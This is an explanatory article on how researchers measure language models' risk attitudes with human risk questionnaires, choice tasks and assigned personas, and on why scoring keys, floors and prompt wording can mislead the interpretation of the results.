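# Measuring the risk preferences of language models with questionnaires and assigned personas

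## What it means to ask a language model about risk

Economists, psychologists and financial advisers use questionnaires to find out how much risk a person will accept. Since about 2023, researchers have given such questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and scored the answers as they would score a person's. In many of these studies, researchers ask the questions once in neutral terms and once after telling the model to answer as a cautious or bold person.

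Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, asked 50 models how willing they were, in general, to take risks, on a scale from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (very willing). Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small and now outdated model from 2023, gave an average answer of 6.28 over 100 repetitions. When the researchers first instructed it "You are a risk-averse agent", the average fell to 3.97. When they replaced "risk-averse" with "risk-loving", the average rose to 8.04.

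The three numbers alone do not establish that 6.28 is the model's own attitude to risk, or that an instruction can change that attitude, though both may be true. The 6.28 could come from a disposition that also governs the model's decisions. It could equally come from a habit of giving mildly positive answers to questions of this type, or from the usual reply of the people who wrote the training text.

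### Three attitudes to risk

A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an average payoff of $50. Given a choice between the toss and a sure $50, a risk-averse person takes the $50. A risk-neutral person has no preference, because they care only about the average payoff. A risk-loving person takes the toss. Some studies call this last attitude "risk-seeking" or "aggressive".

Risk aversion in this sense is a matter of degree. A risk-averse person may well prefer the toss to a sure $20. If so, some sure amount between $20 and $50 is exactly as good to them as the toss. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent, and the further it falls below $50, the more risk-averse the person is.

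Expected utility theory turns this into a formula. It gives each payoff x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility instead of their average money. A gamble that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the expected utility

U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before (a concave u), the person is risk-averse. If each further dollar adds more (a convex u), the person is risk-loving. A common choice for u is the function with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

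u(x) = x¹⁻ʳ / (1 − r), or u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

The coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), r, is zero for a risk-neutral agent, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-loving one. With r = 0.5, $100 has a utility of 20, so a coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 10. A sure $25 has the same utility, so $25 is the toss's certainty equivalent. With r = −1, the certainty equivalent is about $71. "Constant" means that multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten.

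A researcher can estimate r from a series of choices, but the estimate means little if the formula describes those choices badly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted CRRA and several rival functions to the choices of six models from 2024 and early 2025. CRRA was the best fit for two of the six. Even the best function for each model predicted only 60 to 94 per cent of that model's choices on new gambles, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

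### Self-report and choice tasks

One of the two ways to learn a person's attitude to risk is self-report, in which the person describes that attitude. The 0-to-10 question is a self-report, and so is a yes-or-no item in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) that asks models whether they would say they prefer government bonds or bank deposits to stocks, even at a lower expected return.

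The other way is a choice task, in which the respondent picks between gambles or decides how much to stake. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) contains two examples. In one, the model starts with $100 and names the most it would pay to enter a gamble with prizes of $100, $50 and nothing. In the other, it sees two such gambles and answers with the letter of the one it chooses. The named price is already close to a certainty equivalent, whereas getting a number from choices between gambles requires many pairs and a fitted function.

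Self-report is quick, and it can cover matters that no lottery does, such as health or quarrels with an employer. Its weakness is that no point on the scale from 0 to 10 is defined as risk neutral. When Ouyang and colleagues told the Mistral model that it was a risk-neutral agent, its average answer was 4.72, compared with 6.28 without that instruction. The model may be risk-seeking by default, or the word "neutral" may prompt it to answer near the middle of the scale. We cannot tell which from the self-report. The coin toss avoids this problem because choosing a sure $50 over it is risk averse by definition.

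With human subjects, economists often pay out real money according to the choices, so a careless or boastful answer costs the subject money. A model gains and loses nothing in either kind of test, but choice tasks still have the advantage of looking more like the decisions people may hand over to a model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that a model's self-reports can be inconsistent with its choices.

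### What happens when a model answers

A language model takes text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. To make a chat model, developers first train a language model on enormous quantities of writing. Then they train it further, often on human ratings of its replies, until it responds usefully to questions and instructions.

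When the prompt ends with a request for a number from 0 to 10, the model assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose it gives 60 per cent to 7, 25 per cent to 6 and 15 per cent to 5. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks an answer. At temperature 1, it draws at random using these probabilities. At 0.5, it first shifts them towards the most probable answer, to about 81, 14 and 5 per cent. At zero, it picks the most probable answer, 7, every time. Ouyang and colleagues left the models they ran themselves at their default temperatures, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, so the same model could give different answers from one attempt to the next.

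A model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers repeat the whole questionnaire, starting a fresh conversation for each run, and report an average. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave a seven-question investor questionnaire 100 times to each of three models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers in every run, while GPT-4o varied the most. A hundred runs are repeated samples from one model rather than answers from a hundred respondents, so adding more only gives a more precise estimate of that model's probability of giving each answer.

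The Mistral model's answers also varied more when it was instructed to be risk-averse. Their standard deviation was 2.71 on an eleven-point scale, compared with 1.17 when no attitude was assigned. The average of 3.97 therefore comes from widely scattered answers, and some runs must have produced answers that no cautious person would give.

A persona is a character that the prompt tells the model to answer as. Like any other words in the prompt, the persona's description shifts the probabilities of the answers that follow. It does not change the model itself, and a new conversation starts without the persona. Cho and colleagues began their neutral prompt with "Suppose you are an individual investor" and another version with "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual." The neutral line also assigns a role, but no attitude to risk. A model's default stance is the score it gives when the prompt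 assigns no attitude to risk. Impersonation is answering as a persona whose attitude to risk the prompt states.

### One questionnaire, three questions

Researchers had given language models personality tests written for people, and some extended the practice to risk. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, compared models across five areas of life and reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unlikely to oppose a boss in public or to smoke a pack of cigarettes a day.

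The economist John Horton made a more ambitious proposal in 2023, that models could stand in for people in experiments. In the current version of that proposal, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. They reason that the training text contains a vast record of people buying, bargaining and deciding, together with much of published social science, and that developers then train the models to respond as a person would. A researcher can therefore give a model some money, a set of preferences and a situation, and observe what it does. They want to learn about people and set aside the study of models for their own sake, whereas Ouyang and colleagues want to learn about the models. Both groups may ask a model the same question, so it matters which of three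 research questions the answers are meant to settle.

Asking a language model about risk without assigning it a persona is a way to learn about the model itself, and there is no correct answer. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, caution and boldness are preferences, not mistakes. A researcher can still compare models and check that their answers stay consistent across runs, wordings and tasks.

A model told to play a particular risk attitude can succeed or fail. It should score lower when told to be risk-averse than when told to be risk-loving, and the questionnaire's scoring key determines which answers count as lower. This test uses no human data. Success shows that the model can work out how a risk-averse person would answer, which is close to a test of reading comprehension. It is weak evidence about what the model would choose with no persona.

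Only a comparison with real people's answers can show whether a model's answers predict what people would say. A model can imitate its assigned persona well and still predict poorly. For example, a model assigned the persona of a cautious investor might choose the most cautious answer to every question. This fits the persona perfectly, but that consistency may make the model unlike most cautious investors.

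An experiment by Horton and colleagues shows how much the three can differ, although it concerned sharing money rather than risk. The researchers ran six games on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model. In one game, a player chooses either to keep 600 while another player gets 400, or to keep 300 while the other gets 700.

- By default, Llama-3-70B tended to favour itself and the other three tended to favour the larger total. None of them matched the human subjects well.
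- Told to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff, the models complied almost perfectly.
- To predict people, the researchers had to look up how people had played and mix the personas to fit. For GPT-4o the best mix was 53 per cent self-interested, 37 per cent concerned with the total and 10 per cent concerned with fairness.

The mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094 against human choices in new two-stage games, about half the 0.182 of the models without personas. That is real progress, but their predictions of the share of players who choose a given option were still typically off by about 31 percentage points.

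### A different task: rating a client

All three questions treat the model as the respondent. Asking a model to rate someone else's attitude to risk is a different task, and the literature on financial advice contains both. Hens and Nordlie (2024), in *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard short descriptions of ten bank clients in late 2023. One client was a 24-year-old economics student with an inheritance of 350,000 Swiss francs. The chatbots rated each client from 1 to 5, and the study used the ratings of bankers at a Swiss bank as the benchmark. ChatGPT's ratings differed significantly from the bankers' for four clients, and Bard's for two. The bankers hardly agreed among themselves, and their ratings of the student ranged from 1 to 5.

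A model could rate clients well and still have an erratic default stance on risk, or play a risk-averse investor badly. The reverse is also possible. Applying results from client rating to questionnaire studies therefore requires further evidence.

### Who needs the answers

Financial advice is the most direct application. European and Swiss rules require professional advisers to establish a client's risk profile before recommending anything. Cho and colleagues argue that if personas had no effect on a model, its advice would be based on its own default attitude to risk, whatever the client had told it.

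A model's attitude to risk matters more when the model acts on someone's behalf. If a program invests a company's cash, its choices reflect some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose one for it. Wang and colleagues suggest first surveying the person or company about their risk preferences, then training the model to match. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a firm may tune its procedures to one model's risk stance, and that the supplier may then update the model without notice, leaving those procedures poorly suited to the new version.

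The main attraction of simulated surveys is their low price. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in a company that offers software for such simulations, ran their experiments in minutes and for a trivial sum. They recommend simulation mainly for pilot work, to test whether the wording of a question changes the answers or to estimate how many human subjects a study will need. They still expect researchers to confirm the results with people.

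## The questionnaires and how their answers become numbers

Researchers have given models risk questionnaires ranging from a single question to more than 100 items. Economists, psychologists and financial planners designed most of these questionnaires for people, and tested some on large samples. A model's score depends on the scoring key as well as its answers, and several keys have quirks that matter a good deal when the respondent is a model.

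### Single questions

In the simplest questionnaire, the respondent chooses a label. Ouyang and colleagues gave each model definitions of risk-loving, risk-neutral and risk-averse and asked which of the three described it best. They repeated the question 100 times, shuffling the labels each time. They did not score individual answers, but calculated the percentage that fell under each label, excluding refusals, so a model that refused 90 times and answered "risk-averse" the other ten times would count as 100 per cent risk-averse.

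Ouyang and colleagues based their 0-to-10 question on a 2018 study by Falk and colleagues. The answer is itself the score, so the question needs no scoring key. It asks about willingness to take risks "in general", so a respondent has to decide whether that means financial, physical or social risks.

A single question is a fairly weak measure of risk tolerance, even in people. A well-known example from the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which collects data on what households own and owe, offers four statements, from refusing all financial risk to taking substantial risk for substantial returns. Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues (2015), in *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale*, cite an estimate that puts the question's reliability between 0.52 and 0.59. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance, so at 0.55 chance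 accounts for nearly half of the variation. Grable and Lytton (1999), in *Financial risk tolerance revisited*, mention an older finding that most people misstate their risk tolerance when asked about it directly.

### The Grable and Lytton scale

Grable and Lytton wanted a short test that both financial planners and researchers could use. They collected more than 100 questions from academic and trade publications, cut them to 20 with the help of a pilot study on students, and mailed those 20 to employees of a university in the southern United States. After analysing 1,075 replies, they kept 13 questions.

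Some of the 13 items are gambles with stated odds and others are investment decisions. A few ask for self-description. One of these asks which word comes to mind first when the respondent thinks of "risk", and gives 1 point for "loss", 2 for "uncertainty", 3 for "opportunity" and 4 for "thrill". The item that studies of models most often need explaining is set on a television game show, where the respondent may take one of four prizes:

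| Prize | Average payoff | Points |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in cash | $1,000 | 1 |
| 50% chance of $5,000 | $2,500 | 2 |
| 25% chance of $10,000 | $2,500 | 3 |
| 5% chance of $100,000 | $5,000 | 4 |

Eight items score from 1 to 4 and three score from 1 to 3. The remaining two offer a choice between 1 point and 3. The total therefore runs from 13 to 47. Rutgers' *Investment Risk Tolerance Quiz*, a version for the public, sorts the totals into five bands:

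- 18 or below: low risk tolerance
- 19 to 22: below average
- 23 to 28: average or moderate
- 29 to 32: above average
- 33 or above: high

Every item except the first lists its answers from most cautious to boldest. A model that always picked the first option, regardless of the question, would score 16, in the low band, and one that always picked the last would score 44, in the high band. Random answers would average 30, in the "above average" band.

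There is decent evidence that the scale measures something in people. Kuzniak and colleagues analysed the answers of 160,279 people who took the test online between 2007 and 2013. The average score was 27.5, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and the reliability was 0.77. People with higher scores reported holding more of their savings in equities (a correlation of 0.27) and less in cash (−0.26). These correlations are small, but income, age and other circumstances also affect what people own. When the researchers held such circumstances constant, each extra point on the scale was associated with about 1.4 percentage points more in equities. In the original sample, Grable and Lytton had found a correlation of 0.54 between scores on the scale and answers to the question from the Survey of Consumer Finances.

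None of this evidence carries over to a model automatically. The reliability figure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. It depends on differences between people, so a hundred runs of one model cannot show whether the 13 items measure one thing in models. That would require many different models. The correlation with equities has no counterpart, since a model owns no equities.

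### Why "average" does not mean risk-neutral

A risk-neutral contestant on the game show takes the 5 per cent chance of $100,000, because its average payoff is twice that of the next best prize. Grable and Lytton also calculated that this option has the highest average payoff, but they gave it the top score of 4 because it appears to be the riskiest. This may do no harm when sorting clients, but risk-neutral and risk-loving respondents get the same score on the item.

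It also cannot separate them from the mildly risk-averse. If we apply the CRRA formula to the prizes alone, the long shot is the best choice for anyone with r below about 0.23. The even chance of $5,000 is best between 0.23 and 0.57, and the cash is best above 0.57.

No value of r makes the third prize, a 25 per cent chance of $10,000, the best choice. It has the same average payoff as the second prize but a wider spread, so a risk-averse person prefers the second. A risk-neutral or risk-loving person prefers the fourth. A model that picks the third prize therefore gets 3 points for an answer that fits no consistent attitude to risk in expected utility theory, though it may well fit a habit of avoiding extremes.

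The same thing happens with other items on the scale. One describes a gold mine with a 20 per cent chance of paying back 50 to 100 times the investment, and otherwise nothing. On average an investor gets back at least ten times the stake, so a risk-neutral respondent invests the most the item allows, six months' salary, and scores 4. Another item gives the best and worst cases of four investments. If the two cases are equally likely, the investment with the widest range has the highest average return, and choosing it also scores 4.

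Suppose a risk-neutral respondent gets the top score on these three items, the midpoint score on the two coin-toss items where the average payoffs are equal, and middling scores on the eight items that state no odds. The total is between 34 and 35, in the "high" band, which Rutgers also describes as that of an aggressive investor.

In these bands, "average" means average among people who have taken the test. Their mean score is close to 27, and most of them are probably risk-averse in the economist's sense. Wang and colleagues gave the scale to six models and described those in the average band as risk-neutral. The scores don't support that description, because they show only that those models answered about as boldly as the typical test-taker.

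The two coin-toss items show another limit of the total score. In the first, the respondent receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the respondent receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Counting the initial payment, both items offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cares only about the final sum should answer both the same way.

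Most people do not. Grable and Lytton's average item scores imply that about a third of their sample gambled in the first version and about 70 per cent in the second. They took both items from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. The key gives 1 point for each sure option and 3 for each gamble, so the usual pattern, a sure option in the first version and a gamble in the second, earns 4 points, midway between the minimum of 2 and the maximum of 6. Grable and Lytton read this as moderate risk tolerance, but it could equally be described as caution about gains combined with boldness about losses. The total cannot distinguish the two, so a model's two answers are worth looking at separately.

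### The Charles Schwab questionnaire

The brokerage firm Charles Schwab uses a seven-question form to match clients with portfolios. Cho and colleagues chose it for their study of three models because the firm publishes the questions and the exact scoring. They used the 2024 edition, but the points below come from the 2021 edition of Schwab's *Investor profile questionnaire*, which covers the same seven topics.

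In the first two questions, the client says when withdrawals will begin (1 to 10 points) and how long the money should last after that (0 to 8 points), for a maximum of 18. A client who scores below 3 stops there, and the suggested portfolio is 60 per cent cash and 40 per cent short-term bonds. These answers describe the client's circumstances rather than their attitude to risk, since even a cautious person can have 30 years until retirement.

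The other five questions produce the risk tolerance score:

- *Knowledge of investments:* none 1, limited 3, good 7, extensive 10.
- *Risk the client is willing to take:* lower than average 0, average 4, above average 8.
- *Investments now or previously owned:* bonds 3, stocks 6, international securities 8. Only the highest counts.
- *Reaction when the market and the client's own stock both fall by 25 per cent:* sell everything 0, sell some 2, do nothing 5, buy more 8.
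- *Preferred plan out of five:* from 0 for the plan with the narrowest range of returns to 10 for the plan with the widest.

The maximum is 44, but the chart that turns scores into profiles stops at 40. The client finds the time score on one side of the chart and the risk score on the other, and the point where they meet gives one of five profiles, from conservative to aggressive.

Knowledge and past ownership account for up to 18 of the 44 points, though neither is an attitude to risk. Two clients who answer the other three questions identically can still score 14 points apart if one knows nothing and has owned only bonds while the other is an expert who has owned foreign shares. Grable and Lytton justify items of this kind on the grounds that people who consider themselves experienced investors also tend to accept more risk. There is no particular reason to expect the same tendency in a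 language model trained on many finance textbooks.

These two questions also complicate any test with personas. A persona with no investing experience must answer "none" to the question about knowledge and has presumably owned few investments, so it loses points even if its attitude to risk is unchanged. A study can separate the effect of inexperience from that of risk attitude by reporting each answer, but not by reporting only the total.

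The fifth question has the same problem as the game show question. The safest plan returns 2.6 per cent a year on average, with a likely range from −5.1 to 10.8 per cent. The riskiest returns 7.2 per cent on average, with a likely range from −25.8 to 42.5 per cent. The average return rises with each step up in risk, so a risk-neutral client picks the riskiest plan and gets all 10 points.

### Staking money: the Gneezy-Potters task

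Choice tasks avoid questions about knowledge and self-image. In principle they also allow a direct comparison with risk neutrality, but whether they do so in practice depends on the odds. In a task that Ouyang and colleagues adapted from a 1997 experiment by Gneezy and Potters, the model has $10 and may stake any part of it. It has a 67 per cent chance of losing the stake and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times the stake. The score is the amount staked, from 0 to 10. Ouyang and colleagues also ran versions with $100 and $1,000.

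If the model stakes b dollars, it finishes on average with

0.67 × (10 − b) + 0.33 × (10 + 2.5b) = 10 + 0.155b.

Each dollar staked adds 15.5 cents to the payoff on average, so a risk-neutral respondent stakes the full $10, the most allowed. A risk-loving respondent does the same, because a larger stake raises both the average payoff and its spread. An answer of 10 therefore fits both attitudes, and repeating the question can't distinguish them.

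Below the ceiling the task is more informative. If the respondent considers only the $10 and follows the CRRA formula with r above zero, the best stake is

b = 10 × (k − 1) / (k + 2.5), where k = (0.825 / 0.67)^(1/r).

With r = 0.5 this gives a stake of about $1.29, while a stake of $5 implies an r of about 0.14. So a model that stakes half its money is close to risk-neutral by this measure, though it may appear to be midway between caution and boldness.

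The calculation assumes that the winner keeps the stake and receives two and a half times as much on top, but the prompt's wording is not entirely clear on this. If a model takes "win two and a half times the amount you bet" to mean the total it gets back, the net gain is only one and a half times the stake. Each dollar staked then loses 17.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral respondent would stake nothing. A stake of zero could therefore come from a very cautious model or from a risk-neutral one that interpreted the sentence differently.

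A clearly worded bet with a slightly negative average return would separate risk-neutral respondents from risk-loving ones, which the original bet does not, because only risk-loving respondents would stake anything. Risk-neutral and risk-averse respondents would both stake nothing, so a researcher would want to use both bets to tell all three attitudes apart.

Ouyang and colleagues also used a more realistic allocation task. The model divides money between a stock market fund, with an average return of 9.08 per cent and a standard deviation of 17.93, and Treasury bonds, with an average return of 4.25 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.98. It answers on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means putting everything into the fund. Risk-neutral and risk-loving respondents would again both answer 10.

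### Choosing one gamble: the Eckel-Grossman task

Ouyang and colleagues took Eckel and Grossman's task from a 2008 paper. The respondent picks one of six options, each of which pays a low or a high amount with equal probability. The researchers scored the options from 1 for A to 6 for F. The last column below shows the CRRA coefficients for which each option is the best choice.

| Option | Low / high payoff | Average | Score | Implied r |
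|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 / 28 | 28 | 1 | above 3.46 |
| B | 24 / 36 | 30 | 2 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| C | 20 / 44 | 32 | 3 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| D | 16 / 52 | 34 | 4 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| E | 12 / 60 | 36 | 5 | 0 to 0.50 |
| F | 2 / 70 | 36 | 6 | below 0 |

To see where these numbers come from, take a model that chooses D. It has passed over C, so D must have the higher expected utility:

½u(16) + ½u(52) > ½u(20) + ½u(44).

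Multiplying by two and rearranging gives

u(52) − u(44) > u(20) − u(16).

In words, the gain from raising the high payoff from 44 to 52 is worth more than the loss from lowering the low payoff from 20 to 16. This is true for a risk-neutral respondent, since the gain of 8 is larger than the loss of 4. As r increases, the gain in the high payoff counts for less relative to the loss in the low payoff. Putting the CRRA formula into the inequality and trying different values of r shows that the two sides are equal at about r = 0.71. A respondent with a higher r would have chosen C or a safer option.

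The model has also passed over E, which would have raised the high payoff by another 8 and lowered the low payoff by another 4. This time the loss must outweigh the gain:

u(16) − u(12) > u(60) − u(52).

The two sides are equal at about r = 0.50, and the inequality holds for any higher r. Choosing D therefore implies that r is between about 0.50 and 0.71. As a check, the expected utilities at r = 0.6 are 9.82 for C, 9.86 for D and 9.81 for E.

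Those three figures are very close. Converted into money, they are certainty equivalents of about 30.6, 30.9 and 30.5, so a respondent with r = 0.6 would lose less than half a unit by picking a neighbouring option. A single choice is therefore a rough guide to r, and small changes in wording could easily push a model from one option to the next. Converting a choice into a value of r also assumes that the respondent follows the CRRA formula, which cannot be tested with a single choice.

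Unlike the Gneezy-Potters task, this task can distinguish risk-loving from risk-averse respondents at the riskiest end of the scale. E and F have the same average payoff, but F has the wider spread, so a risk-averse respondent prefers E and a risk-loving one prefers F. A risk-neutral respondent has no preference and may score 5 or 6. Scores from 1 to 4 indicate risk aversion, even though 4 is above the midpoint of the scale.

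An average score over many runs can mislead. The options are evenly spaced in score but cover unequal ranges of r. B covers more than two units of r, and D covers about a fifth of one. Also, a model that picks A, the extremely cautious option, in half its runs and F, the risk-loving one, in the other half averages 3.5. A model that alternates between C and D has the same average, though it is moderately risk-averse every time. Ouyang and colleagues recorded how often each model chose each option, and these frequencies are a better basis for converting to r than the average score.

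### DOSPERT and the problem of the floor

All the scales so far concern money. Someone who is careful with savings may still ride a motorcycle without a helmet, and Grable and Lytton cite evidence that willingness to take physical risks poorly predicts willingness to take financial ones. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) therefore introduced a questionnaire, usually known as DOSPERT (Domain-Specific Risk-Taking), that covers financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. It divides the financial risks into investing and gambling.

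A 2003 version of Weber's *DOSPERT* questionnaire asks respondents how likely they would be to take the action each item describes if they were in that situation, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The items include bungee jumping off a tall bridge, sunbathing without sunscreen and keeping a found wallet that contains $200. The score for each area of life is the sum or average of the ratings for its items.

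The original DOSPERT scale had 40 items. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, shortened it to 30 to suit a broader range of ages, cultures and levels of education. Weber's web page, *DOSPERT scale*, no longer recommends the 40-item version. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* used 50 items, ten for each area, so its totals are not directly comparable with published human scores on either version.

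A likelihood rating can reflect more than willingness to take risks. One person may refuse to bungee jump because the danger frightens them, another because they see no pleasure in it, and a third may jump because they believe it is safe. The project page *DOSPERT Scale* explains that the original questionnaire could also ask how risky each activity seemed and what benefit the respondent expected. With all three ratings, a researcher can check whether people avoid an activity because they think it is risky or for some other reason. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* bases its reported scores only on the likelihood ratings. The ambiguity is greatest for the ethical items, such as shoplifting or cheating in an exam. A model that rates these as extremely unlikely may be risk-averse, or it may have learned in training to treat them as wrong.

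The same study reported each model's total as a percentage of the maximum, 50 × 5 = 250. These percentages are easy to misread because the lowest rating is 1, not 0. A model that answers "extremely unlikely" to all 50 items gets 50 points, or 20 per cent, so scores can range only from 20 to 100 per cent.

To put a score on a scale that really starts at zero, subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the usable range:

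rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 38.4 per cent, which rescales to 100 × (38.4 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 23 per cent. Its average rating was 1.92, just below "unlikely". Taken at face value, the original score would make the model seem considerably bolder than its answers were.

Rescaling keeps the models in the same order but changes the ratios between their scores. The most risk-seeking model in the study scored 61.2, about 1.6 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. After rescaling, the two scores are 51.5 and 23, a ratio of 2.2. Neither ratio shows how many times more risk-seeking one model is than the other, because a rating of 4 does not represent twice the preference for risk that a rating of 2 does.

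The floor also distorts the breakdown by area. The study reports how much each area contributed to a model's total. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical items contributed 10.4 per cent, even though the model gave every one of them the lowest rating. With the floor removed, their contribution is zero.

The researchers were aware of the problem. For a second questionnaire of their own, with 106 ethical items rated from 1 to 7, they also reported how far each score exceeded the minimum of 14.29 per cent, but they did not do this for DOSPERT. The Grable and Lytton scale has an even higher minimum of 13 points out of 47, or 28 per cent. The human average of 27.5 is therefore 59 per cent of the maximum but only 43 per cent of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

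Rescaling every instrument to run from 0 to 100 does not make a model's results comparable across them, because risk neutrality does not fall at the same point on each scale. A model that scored 60 on all of them would not have shown the same attitude to risk each time. Risk neutrality is at 100 on the Gneezy-Potters task, if the task is read as a bet with a positive average return, and at 80 or 100 on the Eckel-Grossman task. A hypothetical risk-neutral respondent would score about 63 on the Grable and Lytton scale. DOSPERT and the 0-to-10 question have no defined risk-neutral point.

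## Writing the persona prompt

When Cho and colleagues changed one line of text preceding the Schwab questionnaire, the scores of all three of their models moved from the cautious to the bold part of the risk scale. The wording of that line matters as much as the scoring key. Researchers have written it in several ways, and their choice limits what they can conclude from a change in the score.

### Four kinds of persona

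The simplest persona is a label, such as "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual." It is short, easy to reuse, and describes only the person's attitude to risk. But the label is ambiguous. In economics, a risk-averse person still accepts some gambles, while in everyday speech the term can describe someone who avoids them altogether. The label also doesn't specify how risk-averse the person is.

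Wang and colleagues instead set a cautious or aggressive tone, mostly by describing a character. Their cautious prompts include a retiree on a fixed income and a parent whose child's college money "absolutely must be there in 15 years". Their aggressive prompts include a venture capitalist looking for "the next 100x investment" and a "degen" (reckless) trader from the online forum WallStreetBets.

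These characters describe more than an attitude to risk. Cho and colleagues distinguish how much risk an investor is willing to take (risk preference) from how much the investor is able to take (risk capacity). The retiree "cannot afford any losses", so even a bold retiree would have reason to choose the safe option. Another cautious prompt asks what the model would recommend to "a very conservative client", which makes the model an adviser rather than the investor.

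A third approach is to describe what the person believes and intends to do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used personas with sentences such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." Such a sentence is closer to a decision rule than to a description of a type of person.

A persona can also make no mention of risk. Cho and colleagues used social profiles such as "an individual investor in your 20s" or "an individual with below average wealth", from which the model has to infer the attitude to risk.

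### Neutral prompts that assign a role

The default prompt in the same study, "Suppose you are an individual investor", is not quite neutral. An investor probably knows something about markets and may own shares. Both earn points on the Schwab form, so the role alone could raise the score.

The comparison with the risk labels has another flaw. The default line describes an "individual investor", while the labelled lines describe only an "individual", so they differ from the default in both attitude and occupation. "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual investor" would have changed only the attitude.

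Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, an earlier version of *AI as Decision-Maker*, assigned a role more openly. They asked each model for its attitude to risk "as an investor but not a language model Assistant", because models refused more often without these words. The wording may well have worked, but it meant asking the model to set aside the role it learned in training and answer as somebody else, which is an awkward way to find out about the model's own attitude.

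The same researchers decided against other ways of reducing refusals, such as promising the model an imaginary tip, because these might alter its preferences. The investor role could also alter them. In the 2025 version, Ouyang and colleagues dropped the role and simply asked "What is your attitude towards risk?" They also added definitions of the three attitudes and tested a different set of models, so we cannot tell how much the role mattered by comparing the two versions.

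Wang and colleagues wrote five "direct" prompts as their neutral condition. One begins "You are an AI assistant", the role that the 2024 prompt told models to set aside. Another asks for "the best option", and a third describes the questionnaire as a test of "decision-making capabilities". The last two suggest that there is a correct answer. A model might therefore look for the option with the highest average payoff, and the Grable and Lytton key would often give that option a high score.

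### What a control without a persona would need

To measure a model's default stance, a researcher would ideally send only the questions and an instruction about the answer format. Each persona prompt would repeat this text with one line added. The shared text should not mention a goal or a best answer.

Okada and colleagues came close to this in their baseline by leaving the persona blank, but they still instructed the model to earn as many points as it could. Someone who takes that instruction literally will maximise average points, as a risk-neutral player would.

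A second control could assign a role without an attitude, such as "Suppose you are an individual." This would show how much of a shift comes from assigning any persona at all. Neither control removes the role that developers train into a chat model. In the 2024 study, Ouyang and colleagues noted that models often declined to answer questions about their preferences, saying they were merely an "AI language model".

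Both ways of handling refusals therefore have drawbacks. Adding a role gets more answers but changes the question. Leaving the role out and discarding the refusals could make models as a group look bolder than they are, because the models that refuse more frequently seem to be more cautious. Among the 30 models in the 2024 study, which date from 2023 or earlier, those that refused the direct question more often also staked less of a $10 endowment. With self-described attitude held constant, 100 more refusals out of 180 were associated with a stake about $1.21 lower.

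A persona may also make a model more willing to answer. If so, the average for the neutral prompt comes from a small, possibly unusual share of the runs, while the average for the persona prompt comes from nearly all of them. Researchers can at least show this by reporting refusals separately for each prompt.

### The circularity problem

A prompt that tells a model it is a risk-averse individual practically gives away the answer when the Schwab form then asks whether it is willing to take lower than average, average or above average risk. The direct question that Ouyang and colleagues used would be even easier to answer, because "risk-averse" is one of the three options and the model could copy it.

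A lower score on items like these may show only that the model followed an instruction. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) call this self-report compliance in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. The model endorses whatever attitude the prompt presents, so its answers reflect the prompt rather than anything stable in the model. The researchers gave 11 models a set of 30 personas. With these personas, the models' self-descriptions were more consistent from one conversation to the next, but they did not generally predict the models' choices any better.

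Still, a test with bare labels can quickly show whether a model follows the instruction, which is useful to know, especially if the model is to advise clients. The test is most informative when the model fails, because there is little reason to trust a model with subtler personas if its score hardly changes when the prompt calls it risk-averse. A fall in the score shows only that the model can follow a simple label, and harder tests are needed to show what else it can do.

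Items that do not repeat the persona's label make the test harder. The game show question in the Grable and Lytton scale does not mention willingness to take risks, so the model has to work out which of four prizes a "risk-averse" person would choose. This is still fairly easy, because only the cautious answer is a certain prize.

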